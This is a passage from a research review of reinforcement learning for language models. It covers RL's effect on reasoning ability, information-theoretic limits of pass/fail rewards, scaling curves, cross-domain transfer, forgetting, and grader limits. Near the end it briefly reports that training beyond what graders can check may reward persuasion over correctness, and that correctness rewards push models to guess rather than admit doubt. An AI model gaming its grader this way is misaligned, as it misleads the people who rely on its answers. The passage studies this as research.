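Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for which choices make a trained model better. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. Then they changed how the untrained model wrote its answers and measured how much of that gain each change recovered.

The first test sharpened the base model's distribution without using the trained model, by raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescaling. On MATH-500, this recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training for three pairs of models. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain over always choosing the most likely token. More answers ended in repetition or without a result.

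This shows that correct rewards do more than strengthen the base model's preferences, which may be wrong on hard problems. But it doesn't refute sharpening in the broader sense, because reinforcement learning could still favor correct answers that the base model sometimes produced. The sampling procedure or the limit of 8,192 tokens could also partly explain the failure.

Next, the researchers ran both models at every position in the answer. If the two models had the same most likely token, the base model chose the next token in its usual way. Otherwise, the trained model's favorite went into the text. This happened at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in an average answer, and accuracy rose to 18.44%. The gain recovered was

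$$\frac{18.44-10.00}{19.32-10.00}\approx 90.5\%$$

with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same method recovered 87% to 107% of the gain across the three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

Each borrowed token also affects what the base model writes next. The answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's usual ones, and every one began with "Alright", the trained model's habitual opening. The researchers separated the effect of this word from that of later choices:

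| How the answer was written | AIME pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, with the base model's own favorite token wherever the two disagreed | 14.74% |
| Base model with the trained model's tokens at about 4% of positions | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |

The opening word alone recovered 35% of the gain, and choosing it is hard to describe as a new mathematical ability. The word probably leads the base model to reason in a careful style it had already learned. The later choices added another 5.2 points, or 56% of the gain.

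Simple rules could not replace those later choices. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it at preset kinds of positions cut accuracy to 4.48%. In a sample of successful answers, 75% of the replacements were ordinary wording changes, and only 2% were openings or pauses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the trained model may be better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong.

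The mixed answers also did well when the researchers allowed many attempts:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The base model catches up with the trained one at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Mixing the two models by borrowing tokens keeps most of the accuracy gain and scores about 6 points higher than either model alone, although the lead over the base model could be due to chance. An 8-billion-parameter pair showed a similar pattern. So the trained model had learned useful choices that didn't show up in its own pass@256, probably because its answers had become less varied. But because the mixture uses both models, its score isn't evidence that the trained model alone can solve problems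 that the base model can't.

### The version of the claim that survives

The claim is best supported for the kinds of mathematics and coding problems that are common in the base model's training data. On these problems, reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, and it often makes rare solutions rarer. A rise in pass@1 here is not evidence of a new ability, especially for a Qwen model on an old benchmark.

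Controlled tests contradict the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can't add abilities at all. In these tests, models learned to solve longer problems that they couldn't solve before training in any practical number of attempts. They did this by combining skills they already had, and there is much less evidence that reinforcement learning creates new basic skills or strategies. AlphaProof suggests that combining existing skills can extend a model's abilities a long way, since more search did not make up for less training.

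The models in these tests are small by current standards. The clearest evidence for new combinations comes from models with 100 million parameters, and the largest models in the pass@k comparisons have 32 billion. Beam has 501 billion, and the largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion. Many of the training runs were also short. Shao and colleagues used 300 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A larger base model may already solve more problems when given many attempts, which would leave less for training to add. But it also has more skills to combine. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger at the scale of current models.

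## The argument that the signal carries too little information

Even if reinforcement learning can teach a model something new, it may teach it too slowly to be worth the price. The argument runs as follows:

1. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information per rollout.
2. As tasks get harder, rollouts get longer and more expensive.
3. So broad gains in capability by this route cost too much.

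The philosopher Toby Ord made the fullest case for this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates that the move from pre-training to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, made a related complaint in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the method "sucking supervision through a straw" because a long attempt produces only one number to learn from. Patel compared this with an entrepreneur who finds out after ten years whether her business succeeded. By then she has learned a great deal, very little of it from the final outcome.

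Karpathy accepts the first premise but not quite the conclusion. He thinks reinforcement learning is still better than pure imitation, because it needs no expert solutions and can find solutions people never would. He expects further progress to need several new algorithmic ideas.

### Counting the bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the policy passes a task with probability p, the verdict carries on average

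$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. With rollouts of 50,000 tokens, that gives:

| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 9.4 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 1.6 |

In the last row, a model that already succeeds 99% of the time learns as little per attempt as one that almost always fails. The final steps toward the reliability that products need therefore also take many attempts.

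In pre-training, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but text becomes more predictable as the model learns, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) uses about 1 bit per token. At 1 to 3 bits per token, a million tokens of text carry 50,000 to 150,000 times as much information as a million tokens of rollouts on a task the policy solves half the time. For a task it solves 1% of the time, the ratio is roughly 600,000 to 1.9 million.

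The second premise makes this worse. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for reasoning rollouts in early 2025 and guesses a million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour or two. Rollouts on software work already run for a median of an hour and a half, so the trend he describes has continued.

The comparison leaves out several things, some of which Ord points out himself. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and training may fall far short of them. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task, while much of the information in web text concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

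The count also covers only the verdict. An agent's rollout contains error messages, search results and file contents that the model didn't write and may not have expected. A policy gradient makes no use of them as things to learn. Thinking Machines shows why with a short derivation. The update G for a rollout is a direction in weight space multiplied by the advantage A. The policy and the rollout fix the direction whatever the reward turns out to be, so everything G reveals about the unknown reward function R has to pass through A:

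$$I(G;R)\le H(A)$$

I is the information that one quantity gives about another, and H(A) is about one bit when the reward is pass or fail. The limit therefore applies to this family of algorithms. A model could learn much more from the same rollout if it were also trained to predict what its tools return, or if it were trained with the denser signals on steps and tokens.

### How few bits can be enough

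DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million rollouts, so its rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, that is the information in fewer than two million tokens of text. The model's AIME accuracy still rose about fivefold. This seems to be partly because a bit of reward improves the model far more than a bit of text does, and partly because the base model needed very little information to improve that much.

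*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay by a writer who at first agreed with Ord, argues that each bit of reward is valuable because it concerns only success at the task, which predicting text improves only incidentally. Most of what pre-training teaches is noise with respect to the task. A reward also carries information about the policy's own mistakes, which no document on the web describes.

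The essay's main evidence is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts, with a loss on every token, works less well than reinforcement learning.

This comparison is weak evidence, because the model wrote those tokens itself and the verdict is still the only new information from outside. Fine-tuning on fresh correct answers has also matched PPO in some tests. The point about relevance doesn't depend on this comparison.

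The further a base model is from solving a task, the more information it needs to learn it. The same essay concedes that reinforcement learning could never teach a model language from scratch, because that would take far too many bits. Reinforcement learning works when pre-training and mid-training have already brought the model close to the right behavior. Game-playing systems that started from nothing had no such training, which may be why they needed enormous amounts of play to learn simple Atari games.

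*LoRA Without Regret* tests how small the change can be. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains small additions to a model's weights. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, scaled using a constant α, and the rank r sets how thin they are. At rank 1, the additions to Llama-3.1-8B have about 3 million adjustable numbers, or 0.04% of the model's total. Thinking Machines trained the model by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. Rank-1 training reached the same peak accuracy as training every weight. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base on harder mathematics, the learning curves for LoRA and full training were nearly identical.

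In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, low-rank additions fell behind once the dataset outgrew them. The bit count predicts this difference. The result supports the first premise, that the signal carries little information, but weakens the conclusion, because training on these problems could not have used more. However, all the tasks were mathematical, and a model that had to improve at hundreds of unrelated kinds of work might need a larger change.

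Developers can also keep tasks near a 50% success rate, where each verdict provides the most information. Microsoft's filter for its business tasks kept success rates between 8% and 90%, which guarantees at least 0.4 bits per rollout at the start of training. But longer rollouts can outweigh this gain. Raising the success rate from 1% to 50% multiplies the information per token by 12, while lengthening rollouts from 10,000 tokens to a million divides it by 100.

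### Measured returns

Bit counts can't say what an extra hour of training buys, so researchers have measured it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They found that accuracy R follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of computing C:

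$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting accuracy, and A (not the advantage here) is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a run starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, a C_mid of 5,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. It reaches 40% after 5,000 GPU-hours and 56.4% after 50,000, but another 50,000 GPU-hours add less than two points, bringing it to 58.1%.

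A change to the method can raise the ceiling or only help the run approach it faster. With B at 2, the same run would reach 57.6% after 20,000 GPU-hours instead of 52%, but it would still level off at 60%. Khatri and colleagues found that many popular adjustments, such as changes to how advantages are normalized, mainly affect speed, while others move the ceiling. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% because it reduced the mismatch between the programs that generate rollouts and those that train on them. Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but led to higher ceilings, so choosing between settings after a short trial would have led to the wrong choice.

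The largest test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half, and the second half followed the prediction closely. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result using a sixth as much compute for reinforcement learning. Returns diminish, as Ord expects, but the point where they run out depends on the method and the base model. The curves describe performance on held-out problems from the training dataset, so they don't predict gains on other kinds of task.

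Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a straight line, on which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The two were almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. After step 200, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that mixed in code bent toward a ceiling. Predictions held up well on mathematics and less well on coding and planning. Extrapolating a straight line by several factors of ten goes far beyond what these data can support.

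The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in chess, where it was practical to vary both stages. Models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters were pre-trained on human games, fine-tuned on worked reasoning, and then rewarded for solving puzzles. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improved accuracy more when the model had been pre-trained on more games. As the total compute budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning also grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same dependence on pre-training. These gains were in pass@1. For the larger chess models, pass@16 barely changed with more reinforcement learning, and more pre-training was often the better way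 to raise it.

The most direct evidence against simply counting bits comes from agents. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, held the number of verdicts at about two million and spread them over more or fewer environments and tasks. If the number of verdicts were what mattered, the results should have been about the same. Instead, the loss L, defined as the negative logarithm of the success rate, fell with the number D of distinct environments or tasks:

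$$L=K\,D^{-\alpha}+L_\infty$$

For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, α was 0.41 for environments and 0.26 for tasks. Doubling the number of environments therefore removed about 25% of the reducible loss, and doubling the number of tasks removed about 16%. When He and colleagues doubled the rollouts per task, they doubled the number of verdicts but removed only about 7% of the reducible loss. In these tests, a new environment meant different tools, state or grading, not just a new problem.

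The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and field they tested, though they make no claim about the exact values. In one comparison, two runs used the same amount of compute but ended 14 points apart because they divided it differently. Much of the inefficiency Ord describes may therefore come from collecting more verdicts on familiar tasks.

### The forecast of October 2025

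In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord quantified the argument using a chart from OpenAI's launch of o1, its first reasoning model. AIME accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computing per answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much computing for reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much training computing. Combining this with earlier estimates, Ord concluded that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much computing for reinforcement learning.

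Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training because they started from a small base. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that leading companies were close to that point and that one more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling."

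Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the gains come largely through longer outputs but doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis and the slopes are estimated from only a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO in their comparison, although at much smaller scale than o1. Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold each year. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December.

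Developers went well past the point where Ord expected cheap scaling to end. Lambert compares the two stages for three models:

| Model | Pre-training, million GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, million GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 (estimate) | about 0.44 | about 4 times (estimate) |

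A higher ratio doesn't always mean more reinforcement learning. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, has the highest ratio mainly because its pre-training was so short, and Beam used about 16 times as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because chips do less arithmetic per hour when they generate rollouts.

Lambert reproduces company-wide estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which include projections for the later quarters. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pre-training falls from 67% to 7% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. Not all of this computing yields more reward. In a November 2026 talk, Lambert lists model graders and the monitoring of models' reasoning as overhead, and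 cites an OpenAI figure that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers.

Ord correctly predicted that reinforcement learning would stop being cheap. Developers kept spending on it after that, so if he expected them to stop, he was wrong. Their spending shows that they expected a worthwhile return, but this is weaker evidence than a measured return.

### What a rising index can show

Overall progress did not slow in the year after the forecast. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous high and ahead of the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later.

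The rise in the index counts against any prediction that progress would stall, but nobody can attribute it to reinforcement learning alone, because the index compares finished models from different companies, which also changed their pre-training data, mid-training, model designs and use of distillation. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a developer would have to train the same base model with different amounts of it and publish the scores, as Khatri and colleagues did at smaller scale.

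Even then, the credit would be hard to divide. In the chess experiments, the gain from reinforcement learning depended on how much pre-training came before it, so part of that gain is due to both stages together. Benchmark scores also depend on how long a model reasons before answering. According to Ord, most of o1's improvement over its base model came from reasoning about 30 times as long, which training made useful but users pay for with every answer.

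Ord argues that reinforcement learning has succeeded so far by deepening models' abilities in the areas developers choose, while sacrificing breadth. Pre-training for one purpose also taught models about thousands of other subjects, and he expects training on rewards to bring fewer such unexpected gains. An index that combines benchmarks is a poor test of that prediction if developers train on the kinds of task those benchmarks measure.

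## The argument that gains stay in the domains trained on

The usual argument for Ord's prediction of narrow gains is that reliable rewards exist mainly for mathematics, code and similar tasks, and that training on those tasks improves little else. If both premises hold, reinforcement learning produces a collection of narrow skills.

A model could still become broadly capable through transfer, where training on some kinds of task improves performance on kinds that developers left out, or through coverage, where developers train on many kinds of task directly. Coverage requires tasks and a grader for each field, while transfer requires nothing extra.

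### Transfer from mathematics

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 20 open-weight models that did well in mathematics. For most, the gains had not carried over to other fields, but they carried over better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by supervised fine-tuning. Because the models also differed in size and data, the researchers ran a controlled test in which they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions, either by GRPO with a reward for the right answer or by fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger model.

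| Average score | Base model | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, code, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

These results seem to contradict the second premise, but part of the gain comes from the base model's low score on the planning test. It scored 10.7%, probably because it failed to answer in the expected format, while every trained version scored above 65%. Without that test, reinforcement learning's gain in the second row falls from 21 points to about 10.

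In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how much the content of training tasks matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm, varying only the prompts and the reward.

| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
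| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics raised the code score by 24 points. But training on chat prompts, with no answer key, raised the code and mathematics scores by about as much. Most of these gains appeared within the first 1,000 prompts. Chat seems unlikely to teach that much mathematics so quickly, so the training probably brought out abilities the base model already had. Better formatting explains little of the improvement, at least on MATH-500, where reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% and formatting errors never exceeded 2%.

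Chat quality, by contrast, improved most with a reward model and open-ended prompts. General-Reasoner, a model trained with answer checks on 46 times as many questions from many fields, scored only 30.3 on the chat test. Model judges graded these answers, but the gap remained on a second chat test after a correction for length and formatting.

Transfer can also be asymmetric. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training on mathematics improved performance in all three other fields tested. Training on those fields either left mathematics performance unchanged or lowered it, by 4 points in the case of database queries.

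### Familiar and unfamiliar fields

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 base models on one field at a time, using 3,000 problems from each of six fields. Performance on mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from other fields. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output improved mainly with training on the same type of problem.

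The researchers hypothesize that pre-training covers mathematics, code and science much better than other domains, so almost any reinforcement learning can bring out those abilities. This fits the experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, in which small models could apply arithmetic to a new kind of story only if pre-training had included enough stories of that kind.

Even within mathematics and code, gains transferred mostly to the easier tests. Training on harder mathematics problems instead of an unfiltered set raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the HumanEval score from 82.3% to 73.1%.

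Cheng and colleagues also trained models on all six fields together in larger runs. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to fill in a grid. Three models of the same size, trained mostly on mathematics or science, scored 1% or less. The test gives partial credit, so scores that low suggest that those models often failed to produce a usable answer. The gap therefore overstates the difference in logical ability, but it is still a failure of transfer.

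These results also bear on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained model at 64 attempts per problem. On zebra puzzles, which are probably rarer in pre-training data, the trained models solved puzzles that the base models could not. Transfer therefore seems easiest in domains where reinforcement learning adds the fewest new abilities.

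### Agents outside their training environment

The second premise looks stronger for agents. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B in one text environment at a time and tested it in three others. The four environments were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (finding products), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments). They first fine-tuned the model so that it had some success in all four.

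| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

All 12 scores in untrained environments fell. Training on household chores nearly halved success in the laboratory, although the two environments require similar actions.

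Training on Sokoban or SciWorld did the least damage. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because these environments give the agent more information to sort through and require longer plans, though four environments are too few to establish that. They tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw. Training an earlier version of the model on Sokoban lowered its WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0%, but only to 24.8% with the added text.

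Training on a wider range of tasks can give better results. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on office work. The model's success rate rose by 17.3 points on new tasks of the same kind, by 9.6 on the related Toolathlon benchmark, and by 5.3 and 3.5 on two other tests of tool use. In another case study, Surge AI reports that training the same base model on office tasks, without any coding, improved its scores on software engineering benchmarks. The company has an interest in this result, but it is at least evidence that agent training does not have to damage other abilities.

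### Forgetting and distance from the base model

Reinforcement learning often does less damage to old abilities than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their scores on six older benchmarks, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost much more.

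Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds solutions close to the base model. They illustrate it with a small network that labels pictures of digits as even or odd, where any even digit counts as a correct label for an even picture. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives the label "4" a probability of 60%, each other even digit 5%, and the odd digits 20% in total. Reinforcement learning samples from these labels and rewards the even ones, so it can reach perfect accuracy by removing the odd labels and keeping the even ones in proportion. The KL divergence from the starting network is then log(1/0.8), or 0.22. Fine-tuning on data that labels every even picture "0" also gives perfect accuracy, but the divergence is log(1/0.05), or 3.0.

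In this toy setting, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. In language models, it explained 71%. Fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize the divergence led to even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting seems to depend more on the solution reached than on the algorithm.

Later work disputes several parts of this account. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models on five recent image-reasoning tasks in sequence and found severe forgetting under reinforcement learning too. They argue that earlier studies used old benchmarks, which the models may have seen in pre-training and so retained easily. They also argue that the divergence should be measured on the old tasks:

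$$|\Delta|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here Δ is the change in average reward on an old task, B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D̄ is the average divergence per token on that task. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token means the average reward can fall by at most 0.1. GRPO's usual KL penalty is computed on prompts from the new task, so it restrains behavior on an old task only if the two tasks are similar. In the paper's experiments, the penalty slowed new learning without preventing forgetting.

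In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning retained more than a fine-tuned one, even though it had diverged further from the base model. But they measured divergence on the old tasks, so the result does not directly test the rule in *RL's Razor*. They also studied only one small model and ran reinforcement learning on top of the fine-tuned version.

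The comparison with fine-tuning is also in doubt. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) credit reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own outputs. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) shows that much of fine-tuning's forgetting can come from aggressive settings. In one case, fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1 point lower on the new tool-use task but 9 points higher on older abilities. In another, gentler fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting.

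This weakens the claim that training on the model's own outputs is necessary to prevent forgetting. It doesn't refute the KL explanation, because a low learning rate probably also keeps the model closer to its starting point. *RL's Razor* also compared many settings, so poor tuning may not explain the whole gap it found.

### Confidence and invented facts

A reward for correct answers gives no credit for admitting doubt. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the policy learns to guess. If wrong answers scored −1, guessing would beat "I don't know" on average only when the chance of being right exceeded 50%.

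Post-training can also make a model's confidence less informative. OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but that post-training weakened the match. The STaR loop often had a similar effect.

The evidence on invented facts is mixed. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a model's score on HaluEval, a test of recognizing invented information, from 35.7% to 40.7%. The scores of the two fine-tuned models fell below 4%, probably because they often failed to give a usable answer. But HaluEval doesn't measure how often models invent facts themselves, so this result doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning on mathematics makes them more truthful.

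### Tasks that remain hard to score

The first premise was closer to the truth when answer keys and test suites were the main sources of reward. Reward models and rubrics are now used to score open-ended answers, despite their known weaknesses, and environments can check many kinds of office work. When Surge AI gave partial credit for each criterion an attempt met in one experiment, the share of training tasks that produced any reward rose from 16.8% to 82.7%.

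Some tasks are still hard to score. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) say in *RLVE* that nobody can write a program to compute the reward for creative writing or in-depth research. The difficulty of such tasks is also harder to control.

Slow results pose a different problem, because even a reliable check may come too late. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, or about 1,750 times a year. Developers training a model to plan business strategy might wait a year to find out whether one plan worked. They could reward early signs of success instead, but it would take a year to find out whether those signs predicted success.

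Taste is quicker to measure, since a reader can compare two stories in minutes. But a reward based on these comparisons favors what most readers like immediately, so a story that a few people love may score poorly. When people disagree about what counts as good, as they do about political essays, the score depends on whom the developer asks. Collecting more ratings makes the average more precise but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

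### Training on many environments

The case for coverage relies on an analogy with pre-training. A model learns general language skills from web text on thousands of subjects, and no single subject would teach them. Training in enough different environments might likewise teach general skills such as planning, checking and recovering from errors. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) stresses that only new environments, not extra attempts or tasks, introduce different rules.

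Zeng and colleagues tested this by training each of four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments in separate runs with the same setup. Each environment generates problems of one kind, such as sorting numbers or solving sudoku, and makes them harder as the model improves. All four models did better on 50 environments left out of training when they had trained on more environments. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the gain must have come from the variety of problems.

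The 50 test environments came from the same collection as the training environments, so they are a fairly easy test of generalization. Training on 400 environments also raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six outside benchmarks by 3.4 points. The model had stopped improving on its original data, and continuing with those data instead for more than three times as long added only 0.5 points.

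For tool use, *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from zero to 1,978. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500 environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) found diminishing returns even between 50 and 85 environments.

The benefit of adding environments depends heavily on how they differ. In agent experiments by He and colleagues, changing only the problems inside an environment helped very little, and adding more tasks brought almost no improvement when there were few environments. They also compared training on 64 variations of one software repository with training on eight variations of each of eight repositories, using the same amount of compute and the same number of environments. Success on repositories outside the training set was 18.0% with one training repository and 26.1% with eight.

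Mixing fields can also cause conflicts, although Cheng and colleagues saw little sign of them. Their model trained on all six fields matched or beat the single-field models, but it trained on as many problems from each field as they did, and so on six times as many overall. *CARE-RL* (2026) describes a growing set of methods for reducing such conflicts, as developers combine more fields and more kinds of reward. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) instead chooses what to train on next by estimating whether an update in one field will help the others.

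### The cost of each new field

The main objection to coverage is that every new field needs its own environments. Zeng and colleagues built all 400 of theirs by hand. They had tried using leading models to build them, but the resulting environments had ambiguous questions and unreliable checks.

Some kinds of task have become cheap to generate automatically. He et al. estimate that generating one environment costs about $4, or up to $12 including all running costs, compared with about 18 cents for a new task. They also estimate that new settings, such as an unfamiliar repository or app, give the most improvement per dollar as long as each costs less than about $40. A real repository with working tests probably costs more than that. Above that price, a developer looking only at average success would do better to buy more tasks in settings it already has, which would keep training narrow.

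Recombining environments can reduce the number needed. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) joins simple environments into larger ones, for example by running them in sequence. Training on combinations of 50 environments worked about as well on six reasoning benchmarks as training on 300 separate ones. But combining environments can't supply knowledge of a field that none of them covers.

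For professional work, that knowledge still comes from experts, though training may require fewer tasks than the objection suggests. Mercor (2026), another company that sells training data, reports that fewer than 1,000 expert-labeled tasks nearly doubled an open-weight model's score on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of professional work. A later model, trained on about 2,000 tasks, ranked first in corporate law.

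## Whether a model can surpass what grades it

If experts write the tasks and mark the answers, a model trained on their marks might never get past the experts. The argument for such a ceiling applies to any grader:

1. Training can only push a model toward what its grader rewards.
2. A grader can't reliably reward what it can't recognize.
3. So the grader's competence limits the model's.

"Competence" could mean skill at producing answers or skill at judging them. If it means skill at producing them, the argument also depends on the premise that a grader can recognize only work it could have done itself, which is often false. The program that checks Lean proofs doesn't find proofs, but AlphaProof learned to solve Olympiad problems using the checker's results as feedback.

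Random grading errors can cancel out over many attempts, as with noisy answer checkers, so a model can become more reliable than its grader's individual verdicts. Averaging doesn't remove errors that follow a pattern, such as always accepting the same kind of wrong answer, so these errors can still limit the model.

The limit therefore differs from grader to grader. People can prefer an answer that they couldn't have written, but they can reward only the quality they notice in the time they have. Beyond that point, training may reward persuasion, as in the experiments where ratings rose but correctness didn't. Model judges have the same weakness. A test suite can pass a program that is better than its author could write, but it also passes a program that fails only on inputs the author didn't think to test. A proof checker accepts a valid proof of any difficulty, so the main limits are whether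 the model finds one and whether someone has stated the problem formally.

### Finding and checking

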